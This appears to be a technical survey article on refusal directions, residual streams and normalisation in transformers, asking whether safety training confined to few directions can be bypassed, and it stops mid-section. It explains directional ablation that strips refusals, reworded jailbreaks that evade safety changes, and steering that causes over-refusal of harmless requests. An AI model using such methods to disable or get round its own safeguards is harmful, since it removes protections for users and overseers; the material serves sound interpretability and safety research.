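# Can normalisation and residual connections bypass safety training confined to a few directions?

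## Refusal directions, the residual stream and normalisation

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A chat model trained this way will list the benefits of yoga but refuse to help with a burglary. In 2024, researchers reported that in each of 13 openly available chat models, they could suppress most refusals by deleting one direction from the vectors the model computes with, even though harmful requests take many forms. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

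If safety training works through such a small part of the model, the rest of the network may retain most of the model's earlier capabilities. It is an open question whether the rest of the network can restore the suppressed behaviour while the safety change remains in place. This is plausible because residual connections carry every vector past each computation unchanged, and normalisation rescales each vector before it enters a computation. Neither operation singles out the directions that safety training uses.

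### One layer of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer updates it twice:

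z = x + Attn(N(x))

x′ = z + MLP(N(z))

Here x is a token's residual stream as it enters the layer, z is that stream halfway through, and x′ is what the next layer receives. N is normalisation. Attn is the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens. It takes in the normalised vectors of all the tokens so far, though the equation shows only one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. The bare x in the first line and the bare z in the second are the residual connections. After the last layer the model normalises once more, and a final matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token.

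The residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that every sublayer has added since. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

This arrangement is called pre-norm because normalisation comes before the sublayer, off the main path. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared it with the original post-norm design, z = N(x + Attn(x)), in which normalisation is on the main path and applies to everything that passes through a layer. They found pre-norm easier to train, and the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes it as the most widely used approach.

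Newer models vary this pattern. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes models that normalise a sublayer's output as well as its input, z = x + N(Attn(N(x))), and includes Google's Gemma 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 among them. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), which draws on the reference code, instead describes OLMo 2 as moving normalisation from the input to the output. It also notes that Qwen3 normalises the queries and keys that attention uses to compute how much to draw from each token. All of these variants still add x without normalising it. The plain pre-norm layer of Meta's Llama models remains a sensible default for analysis, since 47 architectures in the main open-source model library borrow at least one core block from Llama.

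Two versions of N are common. For a vector x with n coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

In the first formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates. The gain vector g holds one learned multiplier per coordinate, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and b is a learned offset. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offset. For x = (2, 4, 4, 8), with every gain equal to 1 and no offset, the root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4.5, divides by the standard deviation of about 2.18, and returns about (−1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61).

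Zhang and Sennrich introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), arguing that LayerNorm's benefit comes from rescaling and that subtracting the mean is unnecessary. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. RMSNorm divides its input x by RMS(x), so doubling x leaves the output unchanged. Before the gain vector is applied, every output therefore lies on a sphere of radius √n, where n is the dimension of x. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gain vector stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid.

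Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". Merging works for the gain vector, whose multipliers are fixed once training ends, but the scaling still varies with the input. RMS(x) depends on every coordinate of x, so an edit along one direction changes the scale at which the next sublayer receives all the others.

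### Finding a refusal direction and deleting it

The method of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, begins with two sets of 128 prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They ran a chat model on both and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. At each layer and each of these positions they took a difference of means:

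r = (average of x over harmful prompts) − (average of x over harmless prompts)

This gives one candidate direction for every layer and position, and the team kept the best of them. They tested the candidates on separate prompts, scoring each by the odds that the model's reply would open with a typical refusal word. Deleting a good candidate had to lower those odds on harmful prompts and leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, while adding it had to raise the odds on harmless prompts. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might represent little more than the word "I". Deleting such a direction would stop the model from writing "I cannot" without affecting refusal itself.

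Deleting a direction means projecting it out. With r scaled to length 1, directional ablation replaces each vector x by

x − (r·x)r

where r·x, the dot product, measures how far x points along r. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (10, 5). Then r·x = 6 + 4 = 10, and ablation leaves (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3), which has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues did this to both x and z, in every layer and at every token. Since the stream is a sum, they could get the same effect by changing the weights so that no term of the sum ever contains r, and they prove that the two procedures are equivalent.

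Ablation removes very little of the vector. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the 13, has 4,096 coordinates per token, so ablation leaves 4,095 independent directions unchanged.

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe replies. The team also added r (at its original length) to the stream at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. One model declined to describe the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Ablation lowered scores on standard benchmarks of general ability by less than 1% on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test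 of common misconceptions, where the edited models did consistently worse.

The equations in the paper omit normalisation, as noted in a footnote. But the experiments used complete models with working normalisation layers, so the results already include any effect those layers have on an ablated vector. In these models, that effect was not enough to restore refusal on most of the test prompts.

The method does not establish that a "refusal direction" represents refusal itself. In a preview post of April 2024, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the same team said that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret. The choice of prompts makes this hard to settle, since the harmful prompts are mostly the ones that models refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies the same formulas to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B,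 contrasts refused with non-refused prompts instead, which fits the name better. The word "single" no longer fits well either, because later work, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found whole families of directions that can mediate refusal. The 2024 result is best read as showing that one well-chosen direction was enough to control most refusals in the models of that time.

### Edits that install safety and edits that remove refusal

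Fine-tuning can make a model safer by changing its weights. Steering can do so while the model runs, by adding a multiple of r to the residual stream. A third method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features plus an error. The researcher clamps one feature, holding it at a chosen value whatever the input. Directional ablation of a refusal direction makes the model less safe, and interpretability researchers use it to find out what refusal depends on.

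Papers often use both steering and ablation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steer three chat models with x + αr, where α sets the strength, and ablate with x − (x·r)r. One of the models is Gemma 2, which doesn't use plain pre-norm layers, so these methods are not limited to that design.

When a researcher removes one component of a network, the others can often partly restore the behaviour it supported, an effect known as self-repair. Whether this weakens or preserves safety depends on the edit. If a developer has installed refusal by steering and the later layers undo half of the push, the model answers some harmful requests again and the safety measure has partly failed. The same mechanism could also undo half the effect of ablating the refusal direction, in which case the model would refuse again and its safety training would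 be sturdier than it looked. Evidence that a network compensates for the loss of a refusal direction is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone can bypass safety training. At most, it suggests that the network has means of compensation that might also counteract an edit that adds refusal, and researchers would have to test that.

The edits also act in different places. Joad and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, ablate at every layer but steer at only one. After steering at one layer, any later layer can write the opposite vector and cancel the edit. Ablation at every layer prevents this by removing each new contribution along r, so any compensation has to use other directions. Measurements of self-repair after steering and after ablation are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same model and the same r.

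### What counts as recoverable

A suppressed behaviour is recoverable if it returns while the edit stays in place. For example, if a developer steers a model towards refusal and a reworded request gets a harmful answer with the steering still on, that answer was recoverable. Harmful answers that return when the developer turns the steering off are not evidence of recoverability.

Retraining a model also doesn't count as a bypass. Arditi and colleagues cite several earlier studies that cheaply undid safety training by fine-tuning on harmful examples. These studies matter a great deal to anyone who releases model weights, but further training can overwrite the safety change, so they don't show whether the original network had a way around it. Less obviously, the 2024 result doesn't show a bypass either, because a bypass would have to leave the safeguard working, and ablation removes it by deleting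 the direction through which refusal acts.

The 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues reports something close to a recovery of refusal. They removed the refusal direction from the weights of several models and measured how often harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench, a set of 159 test behaviours. With Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 79.9% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 22.6% with the default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe. For the 70B version, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The refusal direction was missing from the weights in both conditions, so the safer behaviour came back by some other route. Qwen 7B showed no similar recovery, with a rate of 79.2% under its own system prompt and 75.5% under Llama's. The team tried 12 different system prompts and found Llama 2 far more sensitive to them than Qwen, but did not establish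 why.

Even there, one can only say "safer behaviour", because a model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing. Arditi and colleagues used two scores for this reason. Their refusal score checks whether a reply contains any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Their safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The two scores can disagree in both directions. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one ablated model explained that the Earth is round, which counts as no refusal and no harm. Another produced what looked like instructions for a dangerous device but contained nothing dangerous. A third opened with a stock refusal and then gave harmful advice.

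Neither score measures competence. Llama Guard 2 classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and it can label a confident, harmful-sounding answer unsafe even if the answer would never work. A test that counts only missing refusal phrases would score the lecture on the round Earth as a success for the attacker. Showing full recovery of the suppressed ability would require a third measurement, of answer quality.

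## Where safety fine-tuning puts its changes

Ways to bypass a safety change matter most when the change is narrow. Since 2024, researchers who compared models before and after safety training have mostly found small changes. But they looked for narrowness in different places (the weights, the neurons and the residual stream), and a change can be narrow in one and broad in another.

### Toxic vectors that remain after training

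Some of the earliest detailed evidence comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they trained GPT-2 medium to produce fewer insults and obscenities, then looked for what had changed inside it. GPT-2 medium is an older 24-layer model that continues text and doesn't answer or refuse requests.

Their explanation depends on how an MLP sublayer writes to the residual stream. Each of its 4,096 neurons has a key vector k and a value vector v. Leaving normalisation aside, the sublayer computes

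MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Here σ is a non-linear function that is close to zero when its input is well below zero. A value vector therefore has little effect on the stream unless the stream has a large enough component along the matching key.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. Many of these raised the probability of swear words and insults. The team next trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model. They built 24,576 pairs, though training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score fell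 from 0.453 to 0.208.

The toxic value vectors were still there after training, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Training had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the stream is (2, 3). Their dot product is 2, so the neuron is active. If training shifts the stream by (−3, 0) to (−1, 3) and leaves the neuron's key and value unchanged, the dot product becomes −1 and the neuron writes almost nothing.

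Such small weight changes can move the stream that far because their effects add up across many neurons. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but GPT-2's σ gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation rather than zero. If that activation is −0.1 and training moves the neuron's value vector by −0.02 along some direction, the stream moves by +0.002 along it. A thousand such neurons move it by 2. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in the earlier MLP layers, where most value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the stream's shift and the negative activations reversed the sign.

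To test this explanation, they enlarged seven of the toxic key vectors so that the shifted stream would trigger them again. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO. DPO's shift was still in place, so this counts as recovery of a suppressed behaviour. But it required a second edit to the weights, and it doesn't show that a prompt could do the same.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their activations after DPO. Doing this for the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons wrote less along the toxic direction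 and the others wrote more, leaving a modest net reduction.

DPO's change is spread across many neurons, but it looks much narrower in the residual stream. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the stream at the final layer, without DPO. By their scores, this lowered toxicity about half as much as DPO did in Mistral 7B, and more than 90% as much in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting one direction can therefore reproduce much of what DPO achieves through every MLP neuron, although that doesn't prove DPO works along the same direction.

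The count is different for refusal in chat models. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, pruned individual neurons and input channels to measure what each group contributed. Removing the 1.3% of units most specific to safety raised the average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 10% to 66%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing 1.4% raised it from 15.5% to 86.5%. Accuracy on general tasks fell by 1.3 and 3.6 points, respectively. As a control, they removed 14.8% of Llama 2's units that seemed redundant, and attack success rose by only 4.6 points.

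These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. Pruning finds parts that are necessary for refusal, and a behaviour can depend on a few such parts even if thousands of others contribute to it. Yang and colleagues also studied a different behaviour, toxic continuations rather than refusal. It is less certain whether the critical parts hold the safety change in any lasting sense. Li and Kim report that freezing 7.5% of the units preserved safety during further fine-tuning, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two earlier lines of work in which freezing safety-critical parameters was not enough.

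### Weight changes that respond to unsafe inputs

Small weight changes could still affect all inputs equally. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, mainly in a transformer of about three million parameters that they trained from scratch on artificial data. Each input combined task tokens, which act as a verb such as "design", with text tokens, which act as its object. Neither part is unsafe alone, since designing a bicycle is fine and so is a history of bombs. For unsafe combinations, safety training taught the model to output a single "null" token, the equivalent of a stock refusal.

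They compared DPO with two other methods: supervised safety fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred response only, and unlearning, which adds a penalty for producing the unsafe one. For each of the three, the team computed the change in an MLP weight matrix,

ΔW = W(after safety training) − W(before)

and compared it with the original matrix W.

The comparison uses the null space and left null space of a matrix. The null space is the set of inputs that the matrix sends to zero. The left null space is the set of directions at right angles to every output the matrix can produce. For example, a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, 0) sends (1, −1) to zero, so its null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1). Its outputs lie on the horizontal axis, so its left null space is the vertical axis.

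Suppose safety training adds a ΔW that maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₁ − 2x₂). The output for an unsafe input (4, 1) changes from (5, 0) to (5, 2), while the output for a safe input (2, 1) stays at (3, 0). The unsafe input now has a nonzero second component, which was always zero under the old matrix, and later layers can use it to trigger a refusal.

Jain and colleagues found this arrangement in the last two layers of their small model. The outputs of ΔW lay largely in the left null space of W (just "null space" in the paper's abstract), much more than after ordinary fine-tuning. ΔW also responded strongly to unsafe inputs, mostly through a few input directions, and hardly at all to safe ones. As a result, the activations of unsafe inputs clustered together, and one direction accounted for about 62% of that cluster's spread, compared with 12% for the largest direction for safe inputs.

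The same study also varied the size of the change by replacing W with W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 separated the safe and unsafe clusters. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This is better evidence than the geometry alone, because it shows that the change in weights controls the refusals.

The same picture explains how a jailbreak can succeed with the safety change fully in place. If rewording moves the unsafe input from (4, 1) to (2.2, 1), ΔW adds only 0.2 where it used to add 2, and later layers receive something close to a safe input. The team built three kinds of artificial jailbreak. All three models output the null token on at least 99.6% of ordinary unsafe inputs, yet most of the attacks worked:

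| Safety method | Safe task added | Safe subject mixed in | Task token absent from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The last column simulates a request in a language missing from the safety data. The team found that successful attacks produced activations resembling those of safe inputs, and that ΔW had little effect on these activations. They left out failed attacks, so the finding describes what successful jailbreaks have in common but can't be used to estimate how often jailbreaks produce such activations.

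It is harder to say how far this carries over to a full-sized model. Safe and unsafe instructions also formed separate clusters in the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models, and the weight difference for Llama 2 lay mostly in the expected left null space. But Meta never released a version of Llama 2 with instruction training and no safety training, so Jain and colleagues had to subtract the base model's weights instead. Their ΔW for Llama 2 therefore also includes the changes from instruction training.

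### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

A narrow safety change may still have more than one dimension. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they trained to refuse a collection of known jailbreaks. The training reduced the average harmfulness score of the replies from 0.65 to 0.05.

At each layer, they recorded the residual stream before and after training and fitted the linear map Wx + b that best turned one into the other. W would be the identity matrix I if training had changed nothing, so they used singular value decomposition to split W − I into perpendicular components, ordered by how much each contributes. They call the result the "safety residual space". Here "residual" means the shift that training produces, not residual connections.

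The effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. If the singular values are 6, 2 and 1, their squares are 36, 4 and 1. The first component makes up 88% of the total and the first two make up 98%, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 85% and 2 at 95%.

With supervised training, the effective rank of the shift was 1 throughout the first ten layers at every threshold tested. It peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, the rank kept rising to the last layer, perhaps because DPO's training data allowed more varied replies. Both shifts spanned few dimensions compared with the residual stream, but in the middle layers each spanned more than one.

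The largest component, which Pan and colleagues call dominant, predicted refusal well in the later layers. At layer 14 it responded mainly to words about a request's harmful subject, while smaller components responded to how the request was framed. One of these responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against refusal in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and promoted refusal.

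The team tested what these components do by removing them. Removing the sixth component at layer 14 made the model stop refusing prompts from PAIR, an automated jailbreak method that often sets harmful requests in imaginary scenarios. The model still refused the other kinds of attack. Removing the dominant component at layer 25 eliminated the refusals that fine-tuning had added.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on bypasses, Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller components but left alone the dominant ones and any smaller ones that correlated strongly with harmfulness. The refusal rate still fell. Harmful prompts moved further from benign prompts along the dominant direction, so the suppression had not made them look benign.

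Rewording jailbreak prompts also bypassed the safety training. An automated procedure rephrased them to avoid the words that contributed most to refusal. The team added examples of this attack and four others to the safety data. With 160 examples of each, the reworded prompts still succeeded 30% of the time, while the other four attacks each succeeded at most 5% of the time. Safety training had apparently taught the model to recognise features of particular jailbreaks as well as the harm itself.

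These findings come from an extra round of safety training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which could already refuse plainly harmful requests. The method detects only what training changes, so Pan and colleagues point out that it will miss features the model already had, such as recognition of toxic content. Refusal could therefore depend on more directions than safety training changes.

### Cones of refusal directions

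In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked which directions can control refusal in a finished model, whether or not safety training created them. Arditi and colleagues had found candidate directions by averaging over prompts, then tested them. Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from a random vector and used gradients to adjust it until it passed much the same tests.

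In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the optimised directions worked as well as the averaged ones when removed and, on average, better when subtracted. Removing them also lowered TruthfulQA scores less, with a drop about 40% smaller across all the models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the averaged direction lowered the score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the optimised one lowered it to 67.9. Part of the drop in TruthfulQA that Arditi and colleagues observed may therefore come from an imprecise direction that mixed refusal with something else.

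The team then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ, they considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

This region is a cone. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which contains (3, 1) but not (3, −1). Only positive multiples are allowed because a negative multiple of a refusal direction pushes the model towards answering. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of more than one dimension in which every direction controls refusal, so each cone contains infinitely many refusal directions.

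Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers are non-linear and deleting one direction may change how much those layers write along another. The team therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected. They still found several refusal directions that met it, and concluded that more than one mechanism produces refusal.

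That conclusion is reasonable but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A gradient search finds vectors that change behaviour when a researcher adds or removes them, but ordinary prompts may never vary much along them. The search also partly depended on the earlier method, because the team generated its target replies by adding or removing the averaged direction.

### How one direction can be enough when several carry refusal

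The 2024 finding and the later ones look contradictory mainly because "refusal has one direction" is ambiguous. It can mean that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal off, or that all the information behind refusal lies along one direction. Changing one direction can be enough even when some of that information lies along others.

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, which represent a harmful subject, a hostile tone and a familiar jailbreak phrase, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 5. A harmful prompt at (3, 2, 2) scores 7, so the model refuses. Deleting the first coordinate leaves 4, and deleting either of the others leaves 5, so the model answers in each case. All three coordinates would look like refusal directions, although each contributes less than half of the score.

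A single direction, (1, 1, 1), also controls refusal. Projecting it out makes the coordinates sum to zero on every prompt, so the model never refuses. One direction is enough here because several features contribute to it.

The toy model also shows how an attacker could get around a narrow safety change without undoing it. Suppose the third coordinate was always 0 before safety training, so the same prompt scored 5 and the model answered it. Training raised the third coordinate to 2, and the model began to refuse. An attacker can reword the prompt so that the other two coordinates fall to 1 while the third stays at 2. The score is now 4, and the model answers again.

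Pan and colleagues' results fit this pattern well, since an early component mattered for one type of jailbreak and a later one for all the refusals that fine-tuning had added. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found fit less neatly, because a real network does more than add up its features. It is still unclear whether these directions are separate mechanisms or different ways of disturbing the same one.

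Removing a single direction also weakens refusal more in some models than in others. In small experiments posted on a forum in 2026, removing one averaged direction made Qwen3 1.7B comply with about 96% of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B with about 80%, and Llama 3.2 1B with 25%. Removing three directions from Llama 3.2 1B raised its compliance to 37%, but removing five brought it down to 30%. The experimenter suggested that refusal in the smaller Llama models occupies several dimensions. That may be right, but a poorly estimated direction would also give a low figure, and an average over prompts isn't always a good estimate. The tests covered only models under 10 billion parameters, and models from a single company both wrote the prompts and graded the replies.

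### What makes the change more or less concentrated

Some of the narrowness may come from the training data. Safety datasets tend to pair many different unsafe requests with the same few refusals. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of two-word sequences at about 0.048 in safety data, against 0.205 in general instruction data. When they trained models with larger shares of safety examples, more of the variance in the residual stream fell along a few components.

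The models also refused more harmless requests. The rate of false refusals rose from 63% with no safety examples to 84% when safety examples made up 40% of the data. Because the rate was already 63% without them, the added examples can't explain most of these refusals. A training penalty that the team designed to discourage concentration in the middle layers provides stronger evidence that concentration matters. With the penalty, false refusals fell by more than 35 percentage points, and scores on general benchmarks held steady or improved. Developers can evidently control how concentrated the representation becomes, but false refusals and benchmark scores can't show whether a less concentrated representation is also harder to bypass.

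The training method may also matter. In another forum write-up from 2026, researchers trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on matched data in three ways: on example replies, on replies with written-out reasoning, and on preferences between replies. In all three models, training with reasoning produced different refusal directions from the other two methods, whose directions resembled each other. The researchers attributed the difference to the training objective, but it could equally come from the data, because the reasoning was extra text written by a more capable model. They also tested each type of jailbreak on only 60 prompts, too few to show reliably that a particular internal arrangement makes a model vulnerable to a particular attack.

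## What normalisation does to an edited direction

Normalisation rescales the result of an edit before it reaches later sublayers, however many directions the edit covers. This enlarges whatever the edit left in place and, in some architectures, can also restore part of the component that the edit deleted.

### Rescaling what remains

Suppose a vector x has length L, and the cosine of the angle between x and r is c. Directional ablation removes a piece of length |c|L, so by Pythagoras the rest has length L√(1 − c²). RMSNorm, leaving its gains aside, brings the original and the ablated vector to the same length. Everything that survives ablation therefore comes out larger than before by a factor of

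1/√(1 − c²)

Suppose x = (3, 1, 1, 1) and r is the direction of the first coordinate. The root mean square of x is about 1.732, so RMSNorm returns (1.732, 0.577, 0.577, 0.577). Ablating r changes x to (0, 1, 1, 1), whose root mean square is about 0.866, so RMSNorm returns (0, 1.155, 1.155, 1.155). Ablation doesn't change the last three coordinates of x, but it doubles their values after normalisation.

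The effect is this large only because x lies mostly along the deleted direction (c is 0.866). At c = 0.3 the enlargement is about 5%, and at c = 0.1 it is 0.5%.

Realistic values seem to be nearer the low end. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the residual stream after the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B. It averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones, which give enlargements of 5.6% and 4.2%. The harmless cosine is this large in magnitude because last-layer vectors cluster around one shared direction, which partly overlaps the refusal direction. Ablation at this layer therefore rescales ordinary text nearly as much as harmful requests. The cosines could be quite different in the middle layers.

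After the last layer, the model computes token scores from the stream using only the final normalisation and one matrix. Dang and Ngo prove that rescaling at this point multiplies every token's score by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring token stays the same. When they ablated the refusal direction there, Llama 3.2 3B still opened 86% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. The model always chose the highest-scoring token in these tests, so rescaling can't explain any of those refusals.

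In earlier layers, size does matter, because the sublayers are non-linear. In the example above, a neuron that activates only when the second coordinate exceeds 1 would be inactive at 0.577 and active at 1.155. Deleting the first coordinate would therefore switch it on, even though the neuron takes no input from that coordinate. Whether this makes refusal more likely depends on what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A 5% enlargement would switch only neurons already close to their threshold. Attention scores can also change. They are products of queries and keys, so making both 5% larger raises a score by about 10%, unless the model normalises queries and keys again, as Qwen3 does.

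Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, worked out this kind of knock-on change for a single layer. Deleting part of an attention head's output changes the halfway stream z, which changes N(z) and with it the output of the same layer's MLP. Khemais derived a first-order formula for the MLP's change, with an error that shrinks as the square of the deleted part's size, then ran 39 ablations on small transformers trained on an artificial task. Predictions of the edited network's behaviour that only subtracted the deleted part were less accurate when the knock-on change was larger (rank correlation −0.83). An MLP would respond to a changed input even without normalisation, and because the formula treats the two as one unit, it can't be used to work out how much of the change comes from rescaling.

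Rewording a prompt can also change the scale. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) lists normalisation among the sources of input changes that move a model from refusing to answering.

Steering usually has the opposite effect, because a strong push lengthens the vector and so shrinks everything else. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), which RMSNorm leaves as it is, compare two pushes along the first coordinate:

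| Push | Stream | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (1.84, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) |
| 6 | (7, 1, 1, 1) | (1.94, 0.28, 0.28, 0.28) |

Doubling the push raises the first coordinate by only about 6% and cuts the others by 40%. No push can raise the first coordinate above 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. Past some point, steering harder towards refusal adds almost no refusal signal and mostly weakens the information about the prompt that reaches the sublayers.

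Rescaling applies only to the copy of the stream that enters a sublayer, so the stream itself keeps its new length. As *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) points out, a sublayer's output does not depend on that length, so its contribution has less relative weight when the stream is long. Ablation shortens the stream, by about 5% when c = 0.3, which gives later contributions slightly more weight. A strong steering push lengthens it and gives them less.

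### How much rescaling restores in ordinary text prediction

Rushing and Nanda (2024) made the main measurement of this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They removed attention heads one at a time from Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama 7B by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text.

An attention head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. This can be compared with how much the score drops when the head is removed. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3.

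Rushing and Nanda had expected later attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of this. To check, they froze the output of every later component and let only the normalisation factor respond to the removal. This recovered a significant part of the lost score, compared with freezing the factor too. Their formula explains why:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

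S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the head's output is removed, and each is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Suppose the correct token scores 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and S is 2% larger than S′. Rescaling the original score adds 0.2, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's lost contribution because it applies to the whole score, of which the head supplied only a small part.

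This happens only if the stream shrinks, and it usually did. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so a head in the last layer is followed only by the final normalisation. For one such head in the 160-million-parameter model, chosen as a clear example, the stream shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and on all of them when the team set the head's output to zero. Directional ablation of the stream resembles zeroing in this respect because it can never lengthen a vector.

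Rushing and Nanda found that, across models, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. This average covers only the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most, and they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because the uncapped shares were too extreme to average. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the figure as up to about 30% of self-repair instead. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, while 30% of self-repair is 0.09. Their appendix supports the version based on direct effect, and they advise reading the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise value.

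These experiments did not test refusal. The models were predicting ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset, and the team removed whole heads rather than a direction.

There is also reason to doubt that this kind of repair would restore refusal. Rushing and Nanda measured the score of one token, but the final normalisation scales all the scores together. If ablation has put "Sure" ahead of "I", scaling up the scores widens the gap. Only LayerNorm's fixed offset, which isn't scaled with the rest, could change that order. The final rescaling can make a model more confident in the token it already favours, but restoring refusal would require changing which token it favours.

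Rushing and Nanda suspected that the repair by normalisation was a side effect of arithmetic and saw no sign that the models had learned it as a backup. They suggested freezing the normalisation factor during ablations as one way to keep a model's internal activations closer to normal.

### Gain vectors that turn a direction

Without gains, RMSNorm multiplies the whole vector by one positive number, so a component that is zero before normalisation stays zero. This holds for any direction, including one that mixes many coordinates, because rotating a vector before or after gain-free RMSNorm gives the same result. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that unequal gains break this property.

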